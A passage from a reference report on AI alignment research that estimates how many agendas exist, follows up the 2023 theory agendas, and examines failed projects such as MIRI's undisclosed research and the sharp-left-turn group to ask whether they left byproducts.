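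With agendas, appearing on the first list takes the place of the mark. Suppose list A has 40 agendas, list B has 30, and 20 are on both. List A therefore has two thirds of the agendas on list B. If list B is a fair sample, list A also has about two thirds of all agendas, so the total is

40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different agendas, so about 10 of the estimated 60 are on neither. With such small lists, chance alone makes this estimate imprecise. The usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% range of roughly 50 to 70 agendas in total, so between 0 and 20 are missing from both lists.

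The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an agenda any more or less likely to be on the other. This assumption fails because everybody who compiles a list has heard of the well-known agendas, so the same names keep appearing and the overlap is too large. The numbers in the example below are invented, but they produce exactly the lists above.

| | Total | On A | On B | On both | On neither |
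|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known agendas | 32 | 24 | 24 | 18 | 2 |
| Obscure agendas | 48 | 16 | 6 | 2 | 28 |
| All agendas | 80 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

Within each group the lists are independent. List A has three quarters of the well-known agendas, whether or not they are on list B, and a third of the obscure ones. But someone who sees only the bottom row's 40, 30 and 20 will again estimate 60 agendas with 10 missing, when there are 80 and 30 are missing, nearly all of them obscure.

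If the coder can tell the two groups apart, estimating them separately gives the right answer: 24 × 24 / 18 = 32 well-known agendas and 16 × 6 / 2 = 48 obscure ones. In practice, the estimate for the obscure group is fragile because it depends on an overlap of only two agendas. If chance had made the overlap one or three, the estimate would have been 96 or 32. The coder would also need to measure how well known each agenda was when the lists were made, since an agenda may have become famous later because of its byproduct.

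Copying between lists increases their overlap, as fame does. The 2024 review started from the 2023 list, so much of the overlap between them was copied and doesn't help estimate how many agendas both missed. Comparing a review with a grant database works better, although the 2023 and 2024 reviews also reported funding and may have found some agendas through their grants.

Other errors make the estimate too high. If five of the 20 shared agendas have different names on the two lists and the coder fails to match them, the overlap falls to 15 and the estimated total rises to 80. The 2025 reorganisation makes this mistake easy to make. Comparing a review with a grant database can also inflate the estimate, because grants rarely fund agendas inside companies. Suppose 10 of the 40 agendas on list A are inside companies. The coder should set them aside, estimate the rest as 30 × 30 / 20 = 45, and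 add the 10 back, for a total of 55 instead of 60.

Careful matching can remove most of these errors, but the effect of fame is much harder to remove. Some agendas had no chance of being on either list, for example because two people discussed them in a private document for a year and never asked for money, and comparing the lists can't reveal those. So once the coder has matched the names properly, the estimate is best read as a minimum.

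## Following up the theory agendas listed in 2023

The theory part of the 2023 index has 18 entries, few enough for one person to follow up all of them. Some were complete plans for building a safe AI, while others studied a single concept, such as what makes something an agent. The compilers estimated the staff of 16 entries. The median was 3 people and the total was about 70, including 15 at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

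These staff figures are rough. A reader supplied the range of four to eight people for "causal foundations" and explained that it depended on how one counted several PhD students who worked on it part-time.

### Coding rules

The tally below is original to this reference. It includes every entry from the 2023 list and counts entries separately even if they later merged. The coder searched the 2024 and 2025 reviews for each agenda by name, then by its stated route to safety, then by its researchers' names.

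An agenda is live if someone in the 2025 review was working on the same route, under any heading. It has faded if its researchers had stopped and nobody else in the reviews seems to have taken over. Everything else is unknown, including agendas missing from both later reviews. Under the two-year rule, the coder could call those faded only after a search found nobody working on them. A review whose compilers spent an hour or two on each entry isn't thorough enough to count as that search. ARC Theory, for example, had nothing public to show in 2023, but its 2025 entry lists five outputs.

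No code is based on evidence from 2026. Arb Research covered the year to 30 November 2025, and the "October 2026" column repeats its findings, so some of the agendas listed as live may have ended since.

The search for byproducts was just as limited. The coder searched the papers and cross-references in the three reviews for anything from one agenda that other groups had used. "Nothing found" means only that this search found nothing. The reviews list what researchers produced but rarely who used it, so the search would miss most outside use of a definition or a theorem. Live agendas have a dash in the last column because only faded agendas count toward the rate.

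| Agenda and subject | Staff, 2023 | Funding, 2023 | 2024 review | 2025 review | October 2026 | Byproduct (lenient / strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda: mathematics of learning agents | 2 | not given | active | active | live | – |
| Open Agency Architecture: plans checked against a formal model of the world | 5? | about £50m | merged into Guaranteed Safe AI | active in merged form | live | – |
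| Provably safe systems: AI that must prove its actions safe | 1?? | unknown | merged into Guaranteed Safe AI | active in merged form | live | – |
| Cognitive emulation: AI that reasons as people do | 11? | millions of dollars | active as Cognitive Software | no public output | unknown | nothing found |
| QACI: a fully mathematical goal for an AI | 3? | $438,000+ | active, one output | no entry found | unknown | nothing found |
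| Causal foundations: causal models of agents | 4–8 | small part of Google DeepMind | active | papers under other headings | live | – |
| Hierarchical agency: agents made up of agents | 4 | $425,000? | active | papers under another heading | live | – |
| Sharp-left-turn group: general properties of goal-directed agents | 2? | $269,200 | no entry found | no entry found | faded | nothing found |
| Shard theory: minds as bundles of learned influences | 4 | not given | active as its "descendents" | techniques under other headings | unknown | activation steering: passes / unknown |
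| Boundaries: what separates an agent from its environment | 1 | under $100,000 | active, half a person | no entry found | unknown | nothing found |
| Disempowerment formalism: defining loss of power | 2 | $60,300 | no entry found | no entry found | unknown | nothing found |
| Performative prediction: forecasts that change what they forecast | 1 | $33,200 | no entry found | no entry found | unknown | nothing found |
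| Understanding optimisation: measuring optimisation power | not given | not given | active, mostly new people | part of a broader heading | live | – |
| Behaviour alignment theory: formal predictions, such as power-seeking | 3 | not given | active | active | live | – |
| ARC Theory: getting an AI to report what it knows | not given | not given | active | active as "Heuristic explanations" | live | – |
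| Natural abstractions: whether different minds form the same concepts | 2? | not given | active | active | live | – |
| Center on Long-Term Risk: preventing catastrophic conflict involving AIs | 15 | £3.4m | active | work under other headings | live | – |
| FOCAL: game theory for advanced AI | 7 | over $500,000 | active | papers under other headings | live | – |

The compilers put in the question marks themselves. The funding figures don't all measure the same thing. The figure for the Center on Long-Term Risk is the whole organisation's income for a year, while the figure for the sharp-left-turn group is money for one researcher.

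### Totals, and a rule that had to change

Eleven of the 18 agendas were live, one had faded, and the status of the other six was unknown. The search found no byproduct of the faded agenda under either set of rules, but the lenient rules gave this result only after they were changed.

The faded agenda belonged to a few researchers who began by studying the "sharp left turn", a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly outgrow whatever was keeping it aligned. They had already published a postmortem when the index came out. One of them, Thomas Kwa, later became first author of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a paper from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Others outside METR use the paper's measure. Arb Research, for instance, lists a post that fits curves to METR's estimates.

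An item passes the lenient test of descent if its makers worked on the agenda or credit it as a source. METR's measure passes because Kwa worked on the agenda, so the lenient rate among faded agendas is one in one. This is absurd, because nothing in the reviews suggests that the measure drew on the earlier work. Under the test as written, everything an agenda's former members later make counts as descending from it.

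Under the amended test, an item must reuse an idea, method or result from the agenda unless its makers credit the agenda. This changes the lenient rate to 0 out of 1 and leaves every other row the same.

A single faded agenda is almost no evidence of how often faded agendas leave byproducts, and the six agendas whose status is unknown could change the lenient rate a lot. Of those six, only shard theory has a candidate that passes the lenient tests. If all six have faded, the rate is one in seven, or 14%. If only shard theory has faded, the rate is one in two. If the other five have faded and shard theory is still active, the rate is zero in six. The strict rate is even less certain, because it is also unknown whether shard theory's candidate passes the strict rules.

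The cohort is more informative about survival. If all the agendas of unknown status have faded, the cohort lost about 22% a year between the 2023 and 2025 reviews, close to the fifth a year implied by Gavin's remark about complete turnover in five years. If none of them have, it lost about 3% a year. Gavin guessed in a footnote that only "a couple" of the agendas in the whole index would still be around in 2028, but even at the higher rate of loss, about five of these 18 alone would remain.

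A snapshot like the 2023 index overrepresents long-lived agendas, which is one reason to expect that a smaller share of these agendas have been abandoned than in the field at large. Theory agendas may also be unusually durable, since one determined person can keep one going without a laboratory or much computing power.

### A continuing agenda

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda changed very little. It aims to develop a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and the kind of AI people want. The theory would define what it means for two such agents to be aligned, and Kosoy would then use it to work out what a training process must do to produce an aligned AI.

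Much of the work develops infra-Bayesianism, an alternative to the standard theory of how to reason under uncertainty. In the standard theory, an agent assigns probabilities to exact hypotheses about the world and can make serious mistakes if none of them is right. This is always true of real agents, because the world is too complicated for any agent to model exactly. An infra-Bayesian agent can use a hypothesis that describes only some features of the world. It then chooses the plan that does best in the worst case the hypothesis allows.

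The compilers listed two people on the agenda in 2023 and three in each of the later reviews. Each time, they described its route to safety in nearly the same way, as fixing formal epistemology, the theory of how to form beliefs, to solve problems in training. In 2024 Kosoy had new results on "bandits", problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs. The 2025 entry has two more papers by Kosoy on learning and decision-making, one with a co-author, and an explanation by Brittany Gelb of why ordinary Bayesian reasoning is inadequate for alignment.

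The agenda still has an entry in 2025, but none of the four funders named in 2023 appears in it. Some of the newer funding was indirect. According to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, ARIA, a British government research agency, was supporting Kosoy for work on a different agenda, Guaranteed Safe AI.

An agenda that is still running isn't necessarily working, and Dávid Matolcsi appears as a critic of this one in all three editions. But as long as Kosoy continues the agenda, it can't be counted in the byproduct rate, however many people borrow its mathematics. Even counting the borrowers would be hard, because a list of papers doesn't show whether Gelb is an outsider who found the theory useful or has joined the agenda.

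### A transformed agenda

Shard theory started as a claim about how minds form. It holds that training gives an agent many separate influences, or shards, rather than one overall goal, and that each shard activates in certain situations. Someone might have one shard for caring about friends and another for seeking sugar, and what the person does depends on which is stronger at the time. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who were developing the theory in 2023, used humans as their main example and hoped it would carry over to AI. If it did, developers could align an AI without giving it a perfect goal, by finding training methods that give shards friendly to humans substantial influence over its behavior.

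Even in 2023 the index's compilers were more impressed by the experiments than by the theory, and praised the group's "really solid empirical stuff" on controlling models by intervening inside them. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* listed the "descendents" of shard theory, which it described as "more of an empirical ML agenda". Its explanation of how the work would lead to safety was almost word for word the same as the year before. The entry still listed a post on whether the theory was true of humans, but it also listed gradient routing, a technique for choosing which parts of a neural network learn from which training data.

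By 2025 shard theory no longer had its own entry. Arb Research mentions it only as a cross-reference in an entry on shaping the characters that models adopt. Gradient routing appears under unlearning, the removal of knowledge or abilities from a model, because confining dangerous knowledge to one part of a network should make it easier to remove. Turner was working with colleagues at Google DeepMind on steering its Gemini models.

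The agenda continues without its name if Turner and his colleagues still want their newer work to strengthen some learned influences and weaken others, but it has probably faded if they now mainly want to remove dangerous knowledge. The reviews contain evidence for both readings, so the agenda is coded as "unknown".

Gradient routing does not yet pass the test of outside use, because the clearest follow-up in the 2025 review is a research agenda by two of the people named in the 2024 shard theory entry.

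Activation steering is a much stronger candidate. Researchers change a model's behaviour by adding numbers to its internal activity as it runs, without retraining it. The 2025 review lists 15 outputs from many groups on activation engineering, the broader name for such methods. Turner worked on both steering and shard theory. Steering was not the theory's goal, and how much credit the theory deserves for it is disputed. Applying the strict test of continued use requires knowing whether, and when, shard theory faded.

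Activation engineering already had its own entries in the 2023 index, with an estimated 15 to 20 people working on it, so shard theory's byproduct was visible when the compilers made the list. Someone who learned about shard theory through activation engineering could have made sure it was listed. Shard theory's row can still be included, but it is a weaker test of a forward count than it seems.

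### An agenda that went silent

The disempowerment formalism was a plan to define, in precise and usable terms, what it means for someone to gain or lose power. Damiano Fornasiere and Pietro Greiner had $60,300 for it through the funding platform Manifund. Their one-line theory of change in the 2023 index was that formalisms would be useful in the future. The index listed no outputs, and neither later review has a matching entry.

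Fornasiere and Greiner had a small grant, and their project may have come to nothing. In 2025, both co-wrote a paper led by Yoshua Bengio, a prominent machine learning researcher, on "Scientist AI", which would model the world without pursuing goals in it. Arb Research treats Scientist AI as a separate agenda. Fornasiere and Greiner may have dropped their formalism, used parts of it in the later work, or finished it and found it less useful than they hoped.

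Meanwhile, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham wrote in 2025 about AI systems that would moderately increase suitable measures of humans' long-term power. This is close to the older idea, so someone who defines the agenda broadly could say that they are continuing it. It could instead count as a faded agenda, with a byproduct if they built on the earlier work or without one if they had never heard of it. Choosing between the three classifications would require reading their citations and asking the four people involved.

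Searching by keyword would make things worse. *Gradual Disempowerment*, the best-known 2025 work with "disempowerment" in its title, is by another group, and an automatic search could easily record it as the continuation of this agenda.

The three agendas missing from both later reviews had one or two people each and about $363,000 between them in the 2023 figures. Tiny projects are probably more likely to end quietly, but compilers are also more likely to overlook them while they are still running. The agendas' funders may know whether they ended, since a grantee who publishes nothing may still have sent in a report.

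There are more records of the other agendas with unknown outcomes. Question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI) was listed with three people in 2023 and with one output and $55,000 in 2024, then dropped out of the review. The boundaries entry fell from one person to half a person before it was dropped, though its main researcher, Chris Lakin, has a 2025 post under a different heading. Conjecture, the company behind cognitive emulation, renamed the agenda and built a programming language for it called Tactics before public updates stopped in 2025. A company can work privately for years, so its silence is weaker evidence that the work has ended than an independent researcher's silence would be.

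### Rows another coder might change

Open Agency Architecture and provably safe systems were separate plans in 2023, although the compilers said they hoped the two would merge. Under Open Agency Architecture, AI would help build a detailed model of the world that people could understand. People would say which futures they preferred, and a formal proof would show that the AI's plan respected those preferences. The plan for provably safe systems would let an AI act only after a separate system had checked the safety proof it supplied.

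By 2024 both were part of Guaranteed Safe AI, which had an estimated 10 to 50 people and more than $10 million in publicly announced funding, some of it from private donors. The plan had also become less demanding. Nora Ammann, who commented on the draft of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, wrote that she usually thought in terms of safe and unsafe states of the world, a more modest target than people's preferences about the future. According to a footnote, the verification was often probabilistic and fell short of full formal proof.

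The tally counts both original agendas as live, because a system of this kind still checks an AI's proposals against a formal model of the world. Someone applying a stricter standard might say that the Open Agency Architecture of 2023 has faded and that the looser programme is a different agenda. Anyone starting from the 2024 list would see only one agenda here and would not have to decide whether the 2023 version had survived.

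Five other agendas coded as live have no separate entry in 2025: causal foundations, hierarchical agency, understanding optimisation, the Center on Long-Term Risk and FOCAL. The coder matched them through people and papers. For example, Jan Kulveit, who led the hierarchical agency work, has a 2025 output called *Hierarchical Alignment* under a heading about what exactly people should align. The match for the Center on Long-Term Risk is weaker. Arb Research names it in connection with models' characters, and Caspar Oesterheld, who was listed in the 2024 entry, appears under theory for systems of several AIs. A stricter coder would mark all five as unknown, leaving six live agendas instead of eleven.

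A more generous coder could instead find no faded agendas at all, which would leave no denominator for the byproduct rate. The sharp-left-turn group wanted to understand goal-directed agents in general, find a useful subproblem and formalise it. Described that way, its approach resembles the 2025 entry for agent foundations. Gavin noticed the same difficulty in 2023, when he said the field's agendas had changed completely "unless you zoom out so far" that only vague headings remain. The tally codes the group as faded because its researchers had moved on and neither later review connects anyone else to their project, but a coder could reasonably disagree.

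Restricting the cohort to faded agendas leaves out cases like ARC Theory. In 2023 one of its topics was mechanistic anomaly detection, or noticing when a model produces an answer for a different reason than usual. A group at EleutherAI took this up, partly with money from ARC, and published a paper on it in 2025. Because the topic was part of ARC's own plan, the work could count as a byproduct only under the lenient version of the test. But if ARC's researchers gave up and EleutherAI carried on, the cohort would gain a faded agenda with a byproduct under that version.

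### Limits of the tally

The cohort is nearly three years old, but the evidence covers only about two of those years. That is short for theory, where it can take much longer for anyone to use a result. It also nearly rules out a strict byproduct, since outsiders would have to have used something from an agenda more than two years after it faded, which means it must have faded by October 2024.

These theory agendas mostly produce definitions, theorems and arguments. Other parts of the field produce more software and datasets, which outsiders can use without accepting the reasoning behind them, so byproducts may well be more common there. They are also easier to detect, because people usually name a software library they use but may not remember where they picked up a way of thinking.

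One reader did all the coding and already knew about activation steering. A second coder might treat the six unknown agendas and the five without their own entries differently, and nobody has measured how often two coders would agree. The later reviews also built on the earlier ones, so if the compilers misunderstood an agenda in 2023, the error could persist in every later edition.

### Grants from 2018 and 2019

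The Long-Term Future Fund's early grants are an older sample, chosen before anyone knew how the projects would turn out. The fund supports work intended to improve the long-run future, much of it on AI safety, and many of its grants go to individuals. In *2018–2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees: How did they do?* (2021), Nuño Sempere followed up the grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something.

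Sempere used public information and did not contact the grantees, which kept the cost down and tested how much an outsider could find out. He left out five grants because of a possible conflict of interest and sorted the other 23, worth $803,650, into five categories.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
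| Not as successful as expected | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

He could not judge 6 of the 23 grants (26%), and those 6 accounted for 36% of the money. They averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the rest.

Eleven of the 23 grants met or exceeded expectations. That is 48% of the total, or 65% of those Sempere could judge. If the six grants with very little information had all gone well, the share would be 74%. Using 65% as the overall rate assumes that those six did about as well as the others, which seems optimistic, since successful projects usually leave some evidence.

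Sempere compared each grant with what one could have expected from it, so a long shot that produced little might still have done as well as expected. None of these figures measures how often grants left byproducts, which have to be something other than the goal. Suppose a fund pays a student to prove a theorem. If the student proves it and nobody ever uses it, the grant has succeeded without leaving a byproduct. If the student fails but writes a program to check special cases, and other researchers adopt it, the program is a byproduct even though the grant failed.

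Grants are also a different unit from agendas. Some of the grants did not fund research, such as one that paid Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment. Others covered a few months of an agenda that continued with other funding. Such a grant can succeed in 2019 even if its agenda fades in 2024, or disappoint even if the agenda continues elsewhere.

The grants are now more than seven years old, but Sempere's follow-up covered about as short a period as the evidence for the theory cohort. A new search could cover the years since. The coder would pick out the grants that supported an agenda, check which of those agendas had faded, and look for outside users of anything they produced. It would make sense to start by contacting the six grantees with very little public information, because another search of public sources would probably miss the same things.

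## Checking the agendas that seem to have left nothing

When a search finds no byproducts, either the agenda left none or the search missed them. Suppose 20 of 100 faded agendas left a byproduct. If a search finds 15 of the 20, the other 85 agendas are coded "nothing found", although 5 of them (6%) did leave a byproduct. If it finds only 4, 96 agendas are coded "nothing found", although 16 of them (17%) left a byproduct, and the measured byproduct rate is 4% instead of 20%.

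A coder can report only where they looked and how likely they were to find something there. This matters most for agendas whose publications stopped, as often happens with research in other fields.

### Experiments that nobody wrote up

Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, measured how often this happens, using a fixed list of funded studies from Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme sponsored by the US National Science Foundation. Researchers apply to TESS to run survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. Reviewers reject more than three quarters of the proposals, and TESS requires samples large enough to detect an effect, so a null result is unlikely to mean just that the study was badly designed or too small.

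The list had 249 experiments from 2002 to 2012. Franco and colleagues searched online for a paper from each one. They found nothing for more than 100 of them, so they emailed the researchers who ran them to ask what had happened and what the results were. They left out 7 experiments that had appeared as book chapters and 21 whose results or publication status they couldn't determine. For the remaining 221, they called a result "strong" if it supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses and "null" if it supported few or none.

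| Result | Never written up | Written but unpublished | Published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4 (4%) | 31 (34%) | 56 (62%) | 91 |
| Mixed | 10 (12%) | 32 (39%) | 40 (49%) | 82 |
| Null | 31 (65%) | 7 (15%) | 10 (21%) | 48 |

Researchers abandoned most null results before writing them up, so journals were not the main obstacle. Researchers published 59% of the null results they wrote up and 64% of the strong ones, and Franco and colleagues found no significant relationship between result and publication at that stage. They also classified 26 detailed replies from researchers who had abandoned null results. Fifteen thought a null result had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting, and nine had moved on to other projects. The other two had later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

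An experiment that was never written up is more likely to have had a null result, but it didn't necessarily have one. Null results made up 22% of all the experiments and 69% of the unwritten ones. The other 14 unwritten experiments had mixed or strong results, so anyone who assumed that every unwritten experiment had a null result would have been wrong almost a third of the time. The researchers avoided that mistake by asking what the unwritten experiments had found.

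These percentages don't carry over to alignment, where an agenda can fail and still leave a byproduct. The rates also differ between fields and change over time. *Reporting all results efficiently*, a proposal for publishing null results, cites an estimate that 50 to 80% of projects funded by two American health agencies lead to no publication. Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2025), in *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, looked at later TESS projects and found that researchers still tended to leave null results unwritten, but much less than before.

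### A search in five steps

The search below starts with public records and ends with questions to the authors, as in the TESS study. The coder asks the authors last so that the questions can be specific.

1. Look for outsiders who cite the agenda's papers and posts, and read the passage to see whether they used anything. This misses a lot of alignment work, because citation indexes cover forum posts badly. It also misses ideas so familiar that nobody cites a source for them.
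2. Search public code repositories for the agenda's software and datasets, including copies under other names. This misses private code inside companies and anything that somebody rewrote from scratch.
3. Read the technical reports and safety documents that AI laboratories publish with their models. They often name the tests that a laboratory ran, but they may leave out training methods or describe a method without its history.
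4. Follow the agenda's researchers into their later work. This can turn up ideas that they reused after the agenda ended, but it misses ideas they passed on in conversation. It also produces false leads, such as the METR measure that Thomas Kwa helped to develop after leaving the sharp-left-turn group.
5. Ask the authors what they made, who used it and what happened to anything they never published. They won't know about every user, and some won't reply. They also have a reason to be generous to their own work, so the coder should ask for a name or a link and check it.

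The coder should spend about the same time on each agenda. Spending a day on a famous one and ten minutes on an obscure one would reintroduce survivorship bias through the search. The record for each agenda should include the date and the steps completed, since "nothing found" is much weaker evidence after one step than after five.

Researchers can estimate how much a search misses by testing it on agendas already known to have left a byproduct. Someone who doesn't already know about the byproducts would have to run the search. The estimate will probably be too low, because the known byproducts are the easiest to find.

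The codes for the three cases below are original to this report. They are provisional because they rest mainly on what the researchers published about their own work, not on all five steps.

### MIRI's undisclosed research

MIRI began a new set of research directions in 2017 and kept the details private. Nate Soares described them in general terms in *2018 Update* (2018). One aim was to find new foundations for optimisation that would be easier to understand and align than gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that trains neural networks. The staff were building software to test their ideas, much of it in Haskell. Soares wrote that none of the staff expected the research to die soon.

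Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares was unsure whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or MIRI had done the work badly.

The public record therefore covers the aims and the ending but almost nothing in between. Some staff were leaving, while others were trying to rescue the work. MIRI thought it might carry some of the insights into future plans "in a different form", and outsiders would find it almost impossible to trace them.

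One lead is a solution Soares mentioned in 2018 to the original version of an older MIRI problem about tiling agents. He had come across it while focusing on the new directions, and he expected a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually". If the paper came out and other groups built on it, the undisclosed research may have left a byproduct after all. Code is a weaker lead. MIRI announced in *2018 in Review* (2019) that it had hired Edward Kmett, a noted Haskell developer. A coder could look through public Haskell libraries by MIRI's staff, but without the private code they couldn't tell which ones came out of this research.

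MIRI's published work from the same years does not fill the gap. The 2020 update highlights infra-Bayesianism and Cartesian frames, a new way of describing the boundary between an agent and its environment, but MIRI was pursuing these in parallel and warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

The agenda counts as faded because nobody is known to be pursuing it and MIRI later described this engineering-heavy work as its focus in 2017–2020. Its byproducts are coded as "unknown" rather than "nothing found" under both the strict and the lenient rules, because there was hardly anything for a coder to search. The agenda was MIRI's largest focus for several years, and the organisation as a whole spent about $7.4 million in 2020.

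### The sharp-left-turn group

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is the postmortem of this group, a long online conversation with contributions from other members. Kwa, Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett started the project at MIRI in September 2022, and three more people joined later. Soares advised them for about one week in six. The group would study a problem, decide that it was intractable or irrelevant, and drop it after a few days or months.

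The members disagreed about what they had got out of it. Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" by the output and thought they had learned very little from the directions they abandoned. Jeremy Gillen said he had learned more in six months there than at any other time in his life, although he agreed the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Barnett's view was in between. The group had initially thought of writing a major paper on the sharp left turn, but never did.

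As an example of the work, Gillen described designing a simple agent that could learn a more detailed picture of the world without changing what its goal meant. Barnett noticed that the agent couldn't plan to gather evidence, and fixing that required the agent to predict its own future planning. This led them to problems MIRI had studied years earlier. The exercise gave Gillen more respect for MIRI's earlier work, but by his own account it produced no insights that were new to other people.

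The group's confidentiality rules make a search harder. Members could share their own ideas freely but needed Soares's permission to share his. Because the project was meant to teach them his way of thinking, they often couldn't tell which ideas were whose. Kwa said that sharing anything would have required a long conversation about which ideas it came from, and that this discouraged them from sharing at all. A coder working from papers three years later is unlikely to trace the origins of ideas that the members themselves couldn't trace at the time.

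After a search of the postmortem and the two later reviews, the code is "nothing found" under both sets of rules. The earlier tally overstated how certain it is that the agenda has faded. When the postmortem came out, Hebbar was still working on a direction he had started that June, and Gillen planned to explore two problems that had come up in the project's last month. The later reviews have no entry for the agenda, so it stays in the faded group for now, but a reply from Hebbar or Gillen could change that.

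### The AISafety.com startup

*Retrospective* (Elverlin, 2023) gives a much fuller account of a failure. Søren Elverlin and three colleagues planned to use GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to automate office work for companies in return for data for alignment research. They had noticed that GPT-3 followed standard procedures even when a person would see a good reason not to. Elverlin suspected that language models in general couldn't reason strategically, which would affect estimates of when they might become dangerous.

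He put in about $55,000 of his own money and received another $50,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. A large company paid $1,300 a month for a preliminary project, then chose its own team for the full one. Experiments with GPT-4 suggested that the behaviour he wanted to study was just a sign of GPT-3's limited ability. He shut the business down in April 2023, after 18 months.

This company narrowly qualifies as a research agenda because it had a hypothesis and a route to safety, and pursued them over two projects. A strict coder might still count it only as a company.

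The startup left some code on GitHub, including a plug-in for Microsoft Outlook that checked documents for the client. The plug-in fails the strict test of outside use because it has only one known client. It meets most of the lenient rules, since it wasn't the agenda's final goal, Elverlin made it as part of the work, and a client at another organisation used it. If the client kept using it after April 2023, this tool for checking Word documents would count as a byproduct of alignment research, though not the kind people usually have in mind when they tell the byproduct story. The lenient code is "unknown" until somebody asks Elverlin, and the strict code is "nothing found", although nobody has checked GitHub for other users.

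AISafety.com later became the name of a website that collects resources on AI safety. The credits in its launch post, *AISafety.com*, list Elverlin as owner and funder, alongside a designer, developers, volunteers and several other projects that supplied material. The site shares a name and an owner with the startup, but it doesn't seem to reuse any idea, method or result from the research. It therefore fails the test of descent unless its makers credit the startup.

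### People, negative results and vocabulary

All three cases left something that the four tests handle badly. The organisers of failed projects often point to what people learned. Elverlin believed he had improved his skills significantly. In *A retrospective after 8 months of work*, Conjecture similarly called Refine "a better fieldbuilding effort than research effort". The programme was meant to help five researchers develop radically different agendas, but it fell short of that goal. In *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, the organiser's list of good things starts with having learned a lot about alignment while preparing.

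These gains may be real, and a funder could reasonably value a good researcher more than a software library. But nearly everyone who works on something for a year learns from it. The theory agendas in the 2023 index had a median of three people. If each person has an 80% chance of leaving with a skill they use elsewhere, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.2³, or over 99%. If almost every agenda succeeds on this measure, it can't help anyone choose between them. It also ignores what the same people would have learned on a different project. Kwa thought he understood alignment much better after his year at MIRI, but the whole field had gained more concrete research directions over the same period, which he called a "huge confounder".

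Negative results have a stronger claim to be byproducts, since a byproduct can be a result. But a negative result is useful only if it makes clear what somebody tried and why it didn't work. MIRI's 2020 statement explains neither, so a researcher with a similar idea can't tell whether MIRI already ruled it out. Elverlin's result is much clearer, although anyone who gave GPT-4 the same tasks could have found it. A negative result should count as a byproduct if an outsider changed or dropped a plan because of it. Counting every abandoned idea would credit the most byproducts to the agendas that failed most often.

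Shared vocabulary is harder to judge. Soares argued that much of MIRI's contribution was "deconfusion", making it possible to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. His examples include early statements of corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it. Such a concept could matter more than any piece of software. But MIRI was trying to produce clearer concepts, so they don't count as byproducts under the strict version of "not the goal". It is also hard to tell whether someone who uses the term has used the idea. A workable rule is to count a concept only when outsiders use its definition to prove or test something, not when they just repeat the term.

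The safest approach is to record people, negative results and vocabulary in separate columns, and to count them in the byproduct rate only if they pass the same four tests as everything else.

### Byproducts that nobody credits

A careful count can also come out too low. Someone may pick up an idea from a faded agenda and forget where they heard it, or use it in a company that doesn't publish its methods. Similarly, if the two social scientists who later published from other samples didn't mention the TESS experiments in their papers, a reader would have no way of knowing about those experiments.

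According to Kwa, MIRI was secretive partly because of a worry that if the sharp-left-turn group discussed its work with other alignment researchers, Soares and Yudkowsky's way of thinking would spread through the field and eventually reach OpenAI, where it would help make AI more capable. Kwa thought there was too little evidence for this. But if it had happened, it would have left no citations, and a coder looking for them would have found nothing.

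Even public work can have a disputed legacy. Kwa remarked in passing that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from how they behave, "didn't go anywhere". But Gavin and his collaborators described training on human feedback as an industrialised form of reward learning, the broader family to which inverse reinforcement learning belongs. This doesn't show that the later method developed from the earlier one, but it suggests that a coder should check before concluding that the earlier work left nothing.

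Counting every resemblance as a byproduct would overcount them, because researchers often reach the same idea independently. Kwa had hoped that Soares understood some ways for alignment to fail that everyone else was neglecting, but the Alignment Research Center was already thinking about them. Gillen and Barnett ran into MIRI's older problems "without really intending to". The coder should therefore record an unexplained similarity as a possible byproduct and report the rate with and without such cases.

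To estimate roughly how many byproducts the search is missing, a coder could take a random sample of tools that alignment researchers use, ask the makers where their ideas came from, and count how often they name a faded agenda that the search had coded "nothing found". This method traces backward from tools that exist, so it can't supply the base rate, and it will miss cases where the makers have forgotten the source.

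## Testing the credit given to famous byproducts

A search can miss byproducts that nobody credits. People who tell byproduct stories are more likely to make the opposite mistake and credit an agenda with a tool that it didn't produce, or that somebody else would have produced a few months later.

This section examines five of the best-known stories using the same questions: whether the agenda faded, whether the tool was unplanned, whether it came out of the agenda, whether others reached it independently, and who used it in 2025 and 2026. The codes are original to this reference and follow the strict and lenient tests set out earlier. Independent discovery is not one of those tests, but it is included because it affects counterfactual credit, the part of a byproduct's value that would have been missing or late without the agenda.

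### Activation steering and shard theory

In activation steering, researchers push a model's output towards a topic or tone by adding a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations. Activations are the numbers that the model's layers pass along as it runs.

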